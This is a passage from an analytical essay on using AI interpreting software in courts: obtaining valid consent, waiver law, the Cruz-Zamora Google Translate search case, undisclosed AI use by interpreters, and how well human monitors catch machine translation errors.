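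Whether a defendant who agrees to software waives, or gives up, the right to an interpreter depends on whether the law counts software as an interpreter. Ohio's statute calls for a "qualified" interpreter who takes an oath, so a defendant with only software would probably have no interpreter in the legal sense. Wisconsin's AB 292, by contrast, would have let AI replace the interpreter without any waiver. If a judge records only that "the defendant consented to AI", an appeal court may not be able to tell whether the defendant waived the right or accepted software as a way of fulfilling it.

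Mr Ortega's consent to the software does not mean that he accepts its mistakes, and the judge should say so on the record. Otherwise the prosecution may argue on appeal that he accepted the risk of errors. His consent also cannot allow the software to do tasks that the court's rules reserve for humans. The Supreme Court of Ohio's draft AI rule, for example, makes no exception for parties who agree, so a defendant who waived the interpreter would have to go without one rather than use software.

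### What valid consent needs

Under the SAFE-AI Task Force's terms, as Spulak lists them, a person can accept or decline the software and be confident of getting a human interpreter in good time. The person can also refuse data collection without penalty and switch to a human at any point. The task force wants plain explanations of privacy and of how much of the interpreting the AI does. MultiLingual describes the underlying principle as opt-in consent "wherever possible", so the software should stay off until the person says yes. "Wherever possible" is weak wording for a court, because a busy judge may decide that getting consent isn't possible.

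The explanation of the program's limits has to be specific. A warning that it may make mistakes doesn't help anyone choose, because human interpreters may make them too. If the program makes one critical error in 200 utterances, as in the earlier example, the judge can say that about one in five 40-utterance conversations contains a serious mistake, and that a mistake today could send Mr Ortega to court on the wrong day. If the court has no such figure for his language, the judge should tell him that too.

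Spulak says a professional should translate this information, and that it should also cover how the court will use and store the person's data. If the same software translated the warning about errors, the warning itself could be wrong. The cost of a human translation is modest because a court can reuse it for everyone who speaks the language. But some people can't read, and some languages are mainly spoken, so the court also needs a recording by a qualified interpreter.

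The right to refuse data collection can conflict with the need for a record. If Mr Ortega could stop the court from recording his words, nobody could later check whether the software had interpreted them correctly. The court can resolve this by asking separately about the vendor's use of his voice. He can refuse to let the vendor keep his voice or train its system on it, but he can't opt out of the court's own record. He should still receive interpreting if he refuses the vendor's use.

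A human interpreter is a real alternative only if the court says when one will be available and provides the service free of charge. For example, the court could say "an interpreter will join us by video on Thursday at ten" rather than "we can try to find an interpreter", which leaves the person guessing. In slides from May 2024, the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) reported a survey of 250 people who use interpreting services by CSA Research, a market research firm. In the survey, 39% agreed that they might choose a machine if they had to pay for the interpreter themselves, and 76% agreed that they might choose a person if someone else paid. The survey leaned heavily towards health care and predates today's systems, but it suggests that a fee could determine many people's choice.

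Refusal can carry less obvious penalties. American courts consider who caused a delay when deciding whether a trial came too late. If Mr Ortega declines the software and the judge postpones the hearing, the court should count that time against itself, because it owed him an interpreter. Agreement may also be only politeness, since someone who has learned never to contradict an official may say yes to anything a judge suggests. NCIHC's *Guidance for contracting AI generated interpreting* (2024), from an American council on interpreting in health care, tells providers to offer the choice in a "linguistically and culturally unbiased" way.

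NCIHC wants patients to have this choice every time a provider uses the software. Under the same rule in court, agreeing in March wouldn't cover a hearing in June. Hospitals follow a similar practice for patients who decline an interpreter. At UConn Health in Connecticut, staff give these patients a form in their preferred language explaining the risks and document it at each encounter, according to Cardoso in *Declining a Qualified Medical Interpreter*. The patient can still ask for an interpreter at any time.

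Mr Ortega needs a way to withdraw consent that does not depend on the software. If he said "I want to stop" in Spanish, the judge would hear only the software's translation, which could be wrong. A red card on the table in front of him would work, for example. When he raises it, the judge stops the hearing and calls a human interpreter, without first using the software to ask him why.

### Why the software can't ask for its own consent

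The same difficulty affects consent from the start. If the software interprets "You don't have to accept this" as "You have to accept this", Mr Ortega may say yes because he thinks he has no choice, and the judge will hear it as free consent. The risk is highest for people whose dialect the software handles badly, who also have the most reason to refuse it. The California Health Care Foundation's *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (2026) reports a similar limit in medicine, where the US health department has said that AI cannot substitute for a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent-related contexts.

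In the Kansas case mentioned earlier, *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal district court had to decide whether a driver had consented through Google Translate to a search of his car. Trooper Ryan Wolting had stopped Cruz-Zamora on an interstate at about 3 a.m. in September 2017. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting typed questions on the laptop in his patrol car and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen. Wolting testified that he typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", pointed to his eyes and then to the car, and that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go". Wolting then found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

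The car's camera recorded the driver's answers, but nobody kept a record of what Trooper Wolting had typed or what the screen had shown. The court had to reconstruct the Spanish question, which was probably about finding a car rather than searching one. Two professional interpreters testified that a Spanish speaker would have had to guess what the trooper meant.

The opinion also describes signs that Cruz-Zamora may not have understood Wolting. Just before his final yes, he seemed puzzled by a sentence about looking for something in front of the car and asked "¿Cómo?", which can mean "How?" or "What do you mean?" Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora then said, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." One of the interpreters counted nine times during the stop when he said he didn't understand, but Wolting had thought his answers "appropriate".

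The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the judge, Carlos Murguia, found that the government hadn't done so. He also found that the driver didn't imply consent by standing quietly by the road during the search. The government argued that Wolting had relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter either. Murguia rejected this too. He thought an officer might reasonably use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable options were available. He suppressed the drugs as evidence.

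In *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), however, a federal court in Texas accepted a similar search after an officer learned "Puedo buscar" from Google Translate. Murguia distinguished that case because the officer had first asked in English and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. In a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a federal court also found consent through Google Translate inadequate but upheld the search on another ground, according to the case note *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*.

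These rulings concern police searches and don't cover how a judge should run a hearing. Software has improved a great deal since 2017, and a current system would probably translate Wolting's question correctly. But a better translation wouldn't have replaced the missing record of what he asked, or shown whether a tired man in a patrol car knew that he could refuse.

Ohio's rule on ordinary waivers already addresses the circularity. *Rule 88. Appointment of a Foreign Language Interpreter or Sign Language Interpreter* (2025), as it stood before Ohio renumbered it, requires a court to use an interpreter, who may take part remotely, when it accepts a party's waiver of the right to one. Software can't fill this role because the Supreme Court of Ohio's draft defines a foreign language interpreter as "an individual". The rule doesn't mention consent to AI, but requiring a human interpreter would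 work there too.

If a court can reach a human interpreter to take consent, it should often have that person interpret the hearing as well. But an interpreter may have ten minutes between cases and not two hours for a hearing, and one person working by video could take consent for several courts in a morning. For a language in which the court can't reach anyone even for ten minutes, it has no safe way to obtain consent. The court then can't use AI interpreting where the argument for it is strongest, unless it is willing to proceed without valid consent and call this an emergency measure.

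Ohio eases this problem by relaxing its standards for the waiver conversation. The court doesn't have to look for a certified interpreter first, as it would for the hearing itself. That makes it easier to find someone to interpret, but a person without legal training may explain "waiver" badly, and the arrangement depends on that explanation. Courts should still try to avoid appointing anyone on the rule's list, which includes relatives, police officers and the lawyers in the case. A court taking consent to AI interpreting would do well to apply the same list, because a relative or prosecutor who wants to finish quickly has a reason to get a yes.

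### An exchange for the record

In the exchange below, the human interpreter interprets everything the judge and Mr Ortega say to each other. The court records both languages. The wording is a model, and a judge would adapt its details to the case.

| The judge's words | A satisfactory reply | What the question is for |
|---|---|---|
| "Interpreter, please state your name and qualifications. Do you and Mr Ortega understand each other?" | The interpreter answers, after a short conversation with Mr Ortega in Spanish. | It proves that a person took the consent, and it can reveal a problem of dialect. |
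| "In a few minutes a computer program would take over from this interpreter. Mr Ortega, what would change for you?" | "The lady goes and a machine talks instead." | It gives notice and tests whether he has understood it. He can't pass by saying yes. |
| "About one conversation in five like this contains a serious mistake. What could a mistake do to you today?" | "I could come on the wrong day and they'd arrest me." | It connects the system's limits to his own case. |
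| "The court will keep a recording. May the company that makes the program keep one too?" | "No, only the court." | It separates the use of his data from the interpreting. His no doesn't end the exchange. |
| "If you prefer a person, an interpreter will be here on Thursday at ten. You pay nothing and I won't hold the wait against you. Which do you want?" | "The machine, but only for the date." | It offers a real alternative and asks for a choice between two things. |
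| "Counsel, have you discussed this with your client in private, through a human interpreter? Is there any reason I should refuse?" | "Yes, this morning by telephone. We agree if it covers nothing except the date." | It shows that he had advice and lets counsel raise risks that he may not see. |
| "If you want to stop, raise the red card. Please show me." | He raises the card. | It gives him a way to withdraw that doesn't depend on the software. |

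The judge then asks whether the prosecutor objects, and finds that Mr Ortega understands the choice, that his agreement covers only the new date, and that he keeps his right to an interpreter and to challenge any error. This finding matters on appeal because the appeal judges will see only the record. If the conversation moves on to his bail conditions, his consent no longer applies, even if the software could interpret that discussion.

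Most of the questions are open because closed ones would repeat the weakness of the Kansas stop. Someone who is confused, frightened or anxious to please can easily answer yes to "Do you understand?" When Mr Ortega describes the risk in his own words, the judge has evidence of what he understood. If he says the machine will help him win, the judge has to explain again or keep the human interpreter.

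The notice and consent exchange takes perhaps five minutes. That may be half as long as a conversation about a date, which is another reason to ask whether the software saves anything. If a court used a signed form instead, the person could still get the information, but they would have nobody to ask questions, and nobody would notice if they looked confused.

### Who else has to agree

A lawyer's agreement to AI interpreting can't replace the client's. A lawyer with three more hearings that morning has their own reasons for wanting this one to go ahead. The lawyer's advice is still valuable, provided it reaches the client through a human interpreter and the prosecution can't overhear it. If a defendant has no lawyer, the judge should explain more slowly and be more willing to refuse the use of AI interpreting.

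The opposing party also depends on the interpreting. Suppose a prosecution witness speaks Spanish and the defendant speaks only English. He can't challenge her evidence if the English he hears is wrong, so his agreement to the use of AI matters as much as hers. A human should normally interpret testimony anyway, and any party should be able to block the use of AI for it. For a message such as "please come back at two o'clock", telling the other side that AI is being used is enough.

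Witnesses are easy to overlook because they have no side in the case. Ohio's waiver rule lets "a party" give up an interpreter but doesn't provide for a witness to do so. That makes sense, since the parties need to understand a witness even if she would happily do without help. But the witness has her own interests too, because a mistranslated answer could make her look dishonest or expose her to a perjury charge, and the system will process her voice. The judge should ask for her consent separately, and neither party should be able to consent for her. NCIHC similarly wants both patients and health-care providers to be able to accept or decline AI interpreting.

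A judge may have to refuse a waiver of the interpreter even if everyone agrees to it. Ohio lets a party waive the interpreter unless the court has determined that one is necessary to protect the party's rights and the integrity of the proceeding. The test includes the integrity of the proceeding because other people also have to live with the verdict, and a court that convicts on a garbled answer fails the public as well as the defendant.

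Applied to AI interpreting, the test gives a judge reason to refuse a person's agreement when nobody has tested the system in the person's language, when the person can't explain the choice back, or when illness, age or distress raises doubts about whether they can decide. A judge should also be suspicious of an agreement tied to something else, such as a prosecutor's offer that expires at noon. A judge who refuses should state the reason and set a date for a human interpreter, so that the person isn't left without a hearing.

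### Consent under the pressure of delay

Suppose a defendant who speaks Uzbek is in jail awaiting a hearing. An interpreter in another country can spare ten minutes to explain the choice between the software and a human interpreter, but no interpreter is available for a full hearing for three weeks. The defendant fully understands the choice and agrees to use the software today. It's hard to say whether that choice is free when the alternative is to wait three weeks in jail.

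One reason to doubt a defendant's consent to AI interpreting is that the court created the pressure to give it. Unlike a shopper who accepts lower quality to save money, the defendant is entitled to both a prompt hearing and adequate interpreting. The court is asking him to trade one for the other because it can't supply both. The less effort it puts into finding interpreters, the more defendants will accept the software to avoid delay. The problem is particularly clear under European Union law, which gives suspects the right to interpretation without delay.

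But if the court refuses to let him choose, he still has no interpreter, and he spends three weeks in a cell to protect a right that he would rather waive for an afternoon. Criminal courts already accept choices made under severe pressure, including guilty pleas by defendants who fear a much longer sentence after a trial. It would be odd to let someone accept years in prison under such pressure, but not an imperfect interpreter at a hearing that might release him. In the survey that the SAFE-AI Task Force presented, 44% of 2,256 respondents agreed that having a machine interpret is better than having no interpreter. Two-thirds of everyone surveyed were interpreters, so this view wasn't limited to people eager to replace them. But the question didn't mention courts, and agreeing with a general statement is different from relying on a machine when one's own liberty is at risk.

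The reply is convincing for this defendant but less so for later ones. A judge can respect his choice while limiting what the court gains from its own failure to provide an interpreter. Restricting the software to the decision on release, as suggested earlier, removes much of the danger. The judge should also keep the interpreter's booking in three weeks. If accepting the software cancelled that booking, the defendant would be giving up a human interpreter altogether for an earlier hearing, and many people in a cell would agree to that without properly considering the later hearing.

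A person who refuses AI-assisted interpreting must be left in the same position as if the court had never offered it. If the wait for a human interpreter was three weeks, he still waits three weeks and keeps his place on the list, and the delay doesn't count against him. If the court moves people who refuse to the back of the list, it is penalizing refusal, even if every consent form states that there is no penalty.

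### When the interpreter is privately using AI

All of this assumes that people know software is involved. An interpreter could conceal it by reading a machine's rendition from a laptop or repeating one from an earpiece. One report described interpreters at conferences reading machine output aloud, though it doesn't show that court interpreters do the same. Remote interpreting would make the practice easy to hide, because a judge on a video call sees only the interpreter's face.

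Concealed use of AI defeats the safeguards because the judge checks a person's credentials and swears that person in, but then relies on the words of a system that nobody has tested for court use. Nobody asks for consent because the court and the parties don't know the system is being used. In the same survey, 89% of 250 people who use interpreting services said they wanted to know whether a person or a machine was interpreting.

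The *Position Statement on AI in Translation Interpreting* (2025) from AUSIT, the Australian professional body for translators and interpreters, requires providers who use AI tools to inform "clients or end users", who can then decide whether they prefer a human. The "or" leaves a gap in court work, where the client may be an agency that supplies the interpreter. A provider could then comply by telling only the agency, which wouldn't help the end users, who are the judge, the parties and the witness.

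The Ohio Supreme Court's published draft code of conduct for interpreters doesn't mention AI in its canons, but several of them apply to its use. Interpreters must take only work they can do proficiently, immediately tell the court about anything that keeps them from complying fully with the code, and protect privileged and confidential communications. An interpreter who sends a lawyer's private advice to a commercial translation service may therefore break the code even if the translation is accurate.

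A blanket duty to disclose "any AI" would be too broad, because even an electronic dictionary or a headset's noise filter may use AI. The safeguards should depend on who chooses the words. An interpreter who looks up a drug's name is still doing the interpreting, so a brief notice is enough. An interpreter who reads out the software's sentences is only voicing AI interpreting, so the court needs the same testing and consent as it would for a synthetic voice. Open use of such tools, with the interpreter checking the output, raises different questions about monitoring.

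The simplest control is to ask interpreters when they take the oath, "Will you use any software that suggests or produces what you say in the other language?" If an interpreter says yes, the judge can refuse the tool or ask the parties about it. An interpreter could lie, and a judge who knows only English will have trouble noticing, but the lie would be on the record and the interpreter could lose their credential for it.

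## Live monitoring by a qualified interpreter

Some interpreters will use AI openly, with the court's permission. The software may speak the interpretation while the interpreter listens for errors, or the interpreter may speak with help from the software. The court's concern is whether the interpreter can stop an error before anyone hears it. The term "human in the loop" doesn't establish this, because a vendor can use it for either arrangement.

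### Three ways to share the work

The Spanish-speaking witness from the earlier example says that a man didn't threaten her and that he told Chuy he had sixty days to pay. Suppose the software misses the negative and translates her denial as "he threatened me".

In monitored AI interpreting, the software speaks to the court and a human interpreter checks its output. For example, when a witness testifies in Spanish, a loudspeaker plays the English, perhaps before she has finished her answer. The interpreter hears the Spanish in one ear and the English in the other. By the time the interpreter notices an error, the judge has already heard it. The interpreter then presses a stop button and tells the court that the rendition was wrong. While the output is correct, monitoring adds no delay beyond the software's own.

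In human release, the software only drafts the interpretation. When the witness finishes her answer, a Spanish transcript and an English draft appear on the interpreter's screen. The interpreter compares the draft with what the witness said, restores the missing "didn't", and reads the English aloud or has a synthetic voice read it, so the court never hears the error. This adds a pause after every answer. If checking takes five seconds (an invented figure), 200 answers will take about 17 minutes longer.

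With an on-screen aid, the interpreter works as usual while the software displays names, numbers and terms, such as "Chuy" and "60 días". The court hears only the interpreter, so the software can cause an error only by misleading the interpreter. It adds no delay unless the interpreter waits for the screen.

| | Monitored AI | Human release | On-screen aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the court hears | The software's rendition, unchecked | A rendition the interpreter has approved | The interpreter's own rendition |
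| What the interpreter follows | The original and the output at once | The original, then the draft | The original, with help on a screen |
| Added delay | None until the interpreter stops the software | A few seconds for each answer | None if the screen keeps up |
| Who answers for the words | The court that chose the system, with the monitor answerable for listening and intervening | The interpreter | The interpreter |

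The last row affects the oath. An interpreter who speaks or approves every rendition can swear to make a true translation, but a monitor can't, because the software produces the words and the monitor will miss some errors. The monitor could instead swear to listen throughout and report every significant error they notice. CEPEJ deals with a similar problem in relay interpreting by making each interpreter responsible for one step. A court that uses monitored AI needs an equally clear division of responsibility, or it may blame the monitor for sentences they didn't produce or have time to check.

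### Why nobody can review simultaneous output in advance

The entry on AI interpreting in *External facing* (2026), part of the World Health Organization's staff guidance, warns that "its simultaneous nature prevents human review". The same entry allows approved tools in meetings with outside participants, "with supervision and editing", which is more permissive than the conclusion of the organization's Wordly test. But if nobody can review the output before it reaches participants, a supervisor can only stop the software or correct its output afterwards.

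Suppose a witness speaks a sentence from second 0 to second 6, and the software produces the English from second 3 to second 9. The monitor can't detect an error until the software says the wrong word, and the judge hears that word at the same moment. If the monitor needs two seconds to recognise the error and press the button, the witness is well into the next sentence by then. Nobody is checking that sentence while the monitor explains the first error.

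A court could hold back the output by, say, ten seconds, as live broadcasters sometimes do. That would give the monitor time to block a sentence but not to replace it, because the next one would arrive while they were composing the correction. Each blocked sentence would leave a gap. Everyone who relied on the English would also be at least ten seconds behind, so a lawyer might object to a question that the witness had already answered.

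Having an interpreter release the AI's output therefore suits only consecutive interpreting, in which the speaker pauses anyway. It works much better for a witness's short answers than for a judge's long speech, during which the defendant would have to wait for each part.

### The monitor's job

Under CEPEJ's Guideline 14, judicial authorities should ensure "appropriate human oversight" of AI-assisted and automated systems, along with procedural safeguards and "mechanisms for verification or correction where necessary". The guideline doesn't specify who should oversee the system, whether they must know both languages or listen during the hearing, whether they may stop it, or how many hearings they may cover. "Where necessary" also leaves open whether anyone has to verify anything. A court could claim to comply by having a clerk who speaks no Spanish check that the system hasn't crashed, or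 by having someone sample recordings a month later, though neither would stop a mistranslation from reaching the judge.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, CEPEJ sets a better standard by saying that technology should help give people conditions comparable to those of professionally interpreted in-person hearings, "particularly where interpreting is AI assisted or automated". The European Union's AI Act adds human oversight duties only for systems classed as high-risk. A court therefore has to define most of the monitor's duties itself.

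The closest existing job is the support interpreter's role in a team. In a May 2026 position paper, NAJIT describes two interpreters who take turns. While one interprets, the other listens to both languages for errors, omissions and additions, and must intervene politely when a significant error occurs. They then confer and correct the record on behalf of the team.

A monitor needs the same qualification as the interpreter they replace, in both language directions, and should understand the witness's dialect. A bilingual employee who can follow a conversation may not notice when the system changes the meaning of a legal term. The monitor also needs practice with the particular system, because its errors differ from a human colleague's. On the prepared speech in Ding's study, the eight best human interpreters averaged about six minor omissions and two minor shifts of meaning, while the best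 system made no minor omissions and nine minor shifts of meaning. An interpreter used to listening for a tired colleague's omissions would have to listen instead for complete sentences that are slightly wrong in meaning.

The monitor must hear the original speech directly from the microphones, on a separate channel from the software's output. In a typical hearing the software also interprets the judge and lawyers for the defendant, through a headset that only the defendant wears. The monitor needs that output too, because nobody else would hear an error in it. Captions need extra care because the systems that Ding tested rewrote their on-screen text while the speaker was still talking, so a correct line could become wrong a second after the monitor read it.

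The stop control should silence the software at once, in both directions, and signal to the judge. NAJIT's support interpreter first asks the court's permission to confer with a colleague. A monitor has no colleague to confer with, and the software would keep interpreting while the monitor waited for permission. CEPEJ already says that interpreters who turn speech into live text for deaf people should be able to signal overload, a technical fault or a need for clarification without this being treated as disruption. Without the same protection, a monitor who has already stopped the hearing several times may hesitate to stop it again.

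The software has to stop whenever its monitor takes a break. NAJIT recommends that team members switch every 15 to 20 minutes, and that an interpreter working alone take a 10-minute break after every 30 minutes. With a lone monitor on that schedule, two hours of interpreting will take two and a half hours. If the court lets the software continue during the breaks, it will run unmonitored for 10 of every 40 minutes.

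The monitor should have no other duties. A support interpreter working with a human colleague can look up terms, keep track of time and manage reference materials because the colleague who is speaking checks their own work and can signal for help. Software does neither reliably, so someone else should run the equipment, keep the log and deal with the vendor.

### How many errors people catch

Interpreters tire quickly. The Illinois Judicial Branch's *Bench Card* (2025), a short guide to team interpreting, warns that accuracy drops significantly after 30 minutes of interpreting, often without the interpreter noticing. The National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators (NAJIT) wants courts to require a team for more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting or 60 minutes of consecutive interpreting. The research it cites for these limits includes a pilot study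 from 1998, so the exact thresholds rest on rather old and limited evidence.

That evidence also concerns interpreting rather than monitoring. NAJIT considers the support role less demanding than active interpreting, and expects the support interpreter to recover mentally before the next turn. But a support interpreter goes back to interpreting after 15 or 20 minutes, whereas a monitor may listen to software all afternoon. Current systems don't flag uncertain output, as *Bridging the Usability Gap* notes, so the monitor gets no warning. Attention also tends to drift when long stretches of output are correct. A 30-minute limit is a sensible starting point for monitors, but nobody seems to have established the right figure.

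It also seems that no published study has measured how many errors interpreters catch while monitoring live AI interpreting. The closest evidence comes from written translation. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the texts, including a missing negation, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. Translators who saw plain text fixed 44% of them.

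These translators worked at their own pace and could reread every sentence. A court monitor hears each sentence once, so the rate in a live hearing could be lower. But some of the planted errors were obscure medical acronyms, which nobody fixed without help. A court interpreter who knows the case might do better on names and dates.

Software may help by marking passages with low confidence scores. Verma (2023) made an early proposal of this kind for courts in *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India to Transcribe*, after the court invited bids in 2023 for a system to transcribe and translate its constitutional hearings. High-confidence text would appear in black, doubtful text in yellow and very doubtful text in red, with underscores for deletions. Verma warned that readers may pay too little attention to the black text. Fluent errors would also appear in black if the system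 gave them high confidence scores.

Highlighting suspect words did help the translators in Sarti and colleagues' study. Three other groups worked with highlights and fixed 60% to 63% of the planted errors. But one kind of highlight, based on the translation model's own uncertainty, covered all 13 errors in both languages, and translators still left 40% of them in place. Highlights did not help with the missing negation, which three of six translators fixed without them and two or three of six fixed with them.

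False alarms were probably part of the reason. The uncertainty-based highlights covered 16% to 20% of the text, and translators changed only about a quarter of the highlighted Italian and a fifth of the highlighted Dutch. Translators called the highlights "more of an eye distraction", and most didn't think they had helped, even though the groups with highlights fixed more errors. Monitors' opinions of a marking system may therefore be a poor guide, so a court should measure the errors they catch when using it. Monitors also have to keep listening to the unmarked sentences.

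Interpreters who check a machine's output can also be misled by its errors. In *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting*, Tan, Braun and Orăsan (2025) had four trainee interpreters work between English and Chinese on scripted medical consultations, with and without a machine transcript on screen. When the doctor prescribed a drug "at 60 mg daily", the transcript showed "60 minutes", and a trainee told the patient to take it for about 60 minutes a day. When the transcript turned "congestive heart failure" into a "congested portfolio", a trainee avoided the absurd phrase but left out the diagnosis.

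Three of the four trainees believed that they relied mainly on their own listening, but their copied errors and eye movements suggested that they consulted the screen often. This automation bias matters when a human must approve the draft before release, because an interpreter who reads the draft before deciding what the witness said may start to remember the draft instead of the testimony. Showing the draft only after the interpreter has taken notes on the answer might reduce this risk, though it would be less convenient.

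### Estimating the errors that survive

Suppose the software makes *e* critical errors an hour, and the monitor catches and corrects each with probability *d*. The expected number that survive is:

surviving errors per hour = *e*(1 − *d*)

The table's figure of six critical errors an hour is invented, as are two of its detection rates. The other two detection rates come from the written test, so none of the four was measured in a courtroom.

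| Detection rate (*d*) | Basis | Errors that survive each hour, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Invented, for a fresh and expert monitor | 0.6 |
| 60% | Sarti and colleagues, lower end with highlights | 2.4 |
| 44% | Sarti and colleagues, without highlights | 3.4 |
| 30% | Invented, for a tired monitor | 4.2 |

Even in the best row, if errors occur independently, the chance that at least one critical error goes uncorrected in an hour of testimony is about 45% (1 − e^(−0.6)).

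Fatigue lowers *d* during the hearing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lone monitor catches 90% of errors in the first half-hour, 70% in the second, and 50% in the third and fourth. If the software makes three errors in each half-hour, then 0.3, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.5 errors go uncaught, a total of 4.2 over two hours. If two monitors take turns and stay at 90%, only 1.2 go uncaught. In this example, taking turns would reduce uncaught errors as much as cutting the software's error rate by about 70%.

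The formula also doesn't show that some errors are easier to catch than others. One system in Ding's study turned a sentence about Google's Sycamore quantum computer into a Chinese sentence about how Google became a towering tree, an error any monitor would catch. In another sentence, a different system rendered "raw computing power" as "real computing power", which a monitor could easily miss because it makes sense.

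As software improves, the obvious errors will probably disappear first. Suppose a system makes ten obvious errors an hour, of which the monitor catches 95%, and two plausible ones, of which the monitor catches 40%. The monitor then misses an average of 1.7 errors an hour (0.5 obvious and 1.2 plausible). If an update removes nine of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones, the software makes 75% fewer errors, but the monitor still misses 1.25 an hour, only about 26% fewer than before. The monitor's overall detection rate falls from 86% to 58%, even though the monitor is just as skilled.

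A court can measure *d* by playing its monitors recordings of mock hearings with known errors and counting how many they catch, separately for the first and last half-hour. This would also show how often monitors stop the software when it was right, which the formula doesn't include. A false alarm interrupts the witness, and a mistaken correction adds a new error to the record.

### What on-screen aids add

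*Lost in Interpretation* (2019), a paper on predicting which terms interpreters will miss, starts from the practice of working in pairs, in which the second interpreter notes down dates, lists, names and numbers for the first. Software can do this part of the job on screen. The paper also proposes showing only the terms the interpreter is likely to miss, so the screen doesn't fill up.

Numbers are the easiest items for an AI tool to help interpreters with. *KUDO Interpreter Assist* (2022) reports that in the developers' own tests, the tool scored about 98% for numerals on a measure that combines how many it found with how many of its suggestions were right. The tool was less successful at finding all the relevant items in general speeches. In an earlier experiment by Desmet and colleagues, cited by Tan and colleagues, students' accuracy on numbers rose from 56.5% to 86.5% when slides displayed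 the numbers. The slides simulated an aid with perfect speech recognition.

The display must also be quick. In *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022) asked eight interpreting students to interpret an English speech into Italian simultaneously. The students heard a beep in place of each number and saw the number on a screen one to five seconds later.

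| Delay | Numbers correct | Numbers spoken with a stumble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 97% | 3% |
| 2 seconds | 97% | 6% |
| 3 seconds | 99% | 6% |
| 4 seconds | 93% | 26% |

Ten of the 25 numbers in the speech came with a referent, the thing the number described. The students rendered 14% of these referents inaccurately at a delay of five seconds and none at three seconds. Because the delay always grew during the speech, tiredness may explain some of the decline in accuracy. A real interpreter also hears the number and doesn't have to wait for the screen. Still, the three-second limit is close to the two or three seconds by which interpreters usually trail the speaker, so a slower aid would force them to fall further behind.

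Getting numbers right doesn't guarantee a much better rendition. In Tan and colleagues' pilot, the average accuracy score was 96.6 without help and 97.1 with terms and numbers on the screen, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. One trainee who saw only the figures reported three test values but not that the patient's results had improved. With a full transcript, the average rose to 98.8 and omissions fell by 74%, but the trainees were also exposed to more machine errors that they could copy.

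These results cover only the English-to-Chinese interpreting of four trainees. The researchers didn't let them take notes, which probably lowered the unaided score, and the video paused after every utterance. The gain could be much smaller in a courtroom with interruptions and an experienced interpreter who takes good notes.

There is less evidence for human release. In a study by Chen and Kruger, which Tan and colleagues also describe, interpreters listened to a speech and repeated it into a speech recogniser. Software translated the resulting text, and the interpreters used both texts to produce their own rendition. Overall quality improved from Chinese into English, and fluency improved in both directions. Repetition could help in court because the recogniser would receive the interpreter's clear speech instead of a mumbled answer in a regional accent. But the interpreters composed the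 final rendition themselves, so the study doesn't show what happens when they only approve a draft.

Interpreters already use such aids outside these experiments. In a promotional article, *Built to assist, not replace*, Antonyan (2026) reports that more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use one product, Intercall. This figure is evidence of demand but doesn't show how accurate the product is. In *The interpreter as developer* (2026), a conference interpreter with more than 100 working days a year found that current consumer services didn't meet interpreters' limits on delay and attention, and built a tool for the purpose over two weeks in August.

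Only the interpreter should see the screen. In the hypothetical courtroom from NAJIT's ethics exercise, lawyers and staff can read the software's English output while the interpreter is speaking, and the judge glances at it mid-answer. The court then has two versions of the testimony, and only one comes from a person under oath. If they differ, a lawyer may quote whichever version helps the client.

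### If an interpreter is there, why use the AI?

Courts consider AI interpreting because they lack interpreters, but monitoring it live requires a qualified interpreter for the whole hearing, or two if the hearing is long. Those interpreters could arguably do the interpreting themselves.

If AI makes *e* critical errors an hour, a monitor catches a share *d* of them, and a human interpreter working alone makes *h* an hour, monitored AI is more accurate only if *e*(1 − *d*) < *h*, or *d* > 1 − *h*/*e*. In Ding's interview, the best system's weighted error score was about 1.6 to 1.8 times the professionals' average. At those ratios, a monitor would have to catch about 37% to 45% of the errors to match an interpreter. The gap between Braun and Singureanu's mock hearings and earlier scores for conference interpreters is larger, roughly three to seven times, and would require the monitor to catch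 67% to 86%.

These ratios are only rough because they count weighted errors of all kinds, not just critical ones. The lower figures are plausible for a good monitor, but the higher ones look hard to reach given the 44% in the written test. Monitored AI could come out ahead for prepared speeches, on which Ding's best system did better than most of the interpreters. But a human interpreter can also have a colleague check their work, in which case the fair comparison is between two people with AI and two people without it.

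Supporters can argue that monitoring is less tiring than interpreting, so one person could cover a longer hearing. NAJIT's view of the support role partly supports this, and one of Tan and colleagues' trainees said that a full transcript reduced the effort of listening. Neither shows that a person can monitor software well for three hours. The monitor has to follow two voices at once and be ready to take over, and the estimate above shows how quickly the benefit disappears when attention drops. If experiments showed that professional interpreters kept detecting errors at a high rate for two hours, the argument would be much stronger.

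A person can properly follow only one conversation at a time, so having one remote monitor cover several hearings could save money but would leave more errors undetected. Courts might consider this for a rare language if only one qualified interpreter is available for three simultaneous hearings. If a monitor who detects 90% of errors when following one hearing divides their time equally among three, they will catch about 30% of the errors in each. With six errors an hour per hearing, about 12.6 of the 18 errors each hour will go undetected.

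If the monitor listened only when the software marked a passage as doubtful, every unmarked error would get through. In Sarti and colleagues' study, a model trained to find translation errors marked only 62% of the planted ones. If the three hearings have long pauses, or can take place one after another, the same interpreter could interpret all of them by video. The saving would then come from remote work and better scheduling, which don't require AI interpreting.

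Software with a good glossary may translate terms such as "arraignment" more consistently than two interpreters who take turns. But NAJIT has teams agree on recurring terms before the hearing, and an on-screen aid can show the agreed translation to whoever is interpreting. Consistency also doesn't help if the term is wrong, as when a court's tool repeatedly translated "court" as a sports court.

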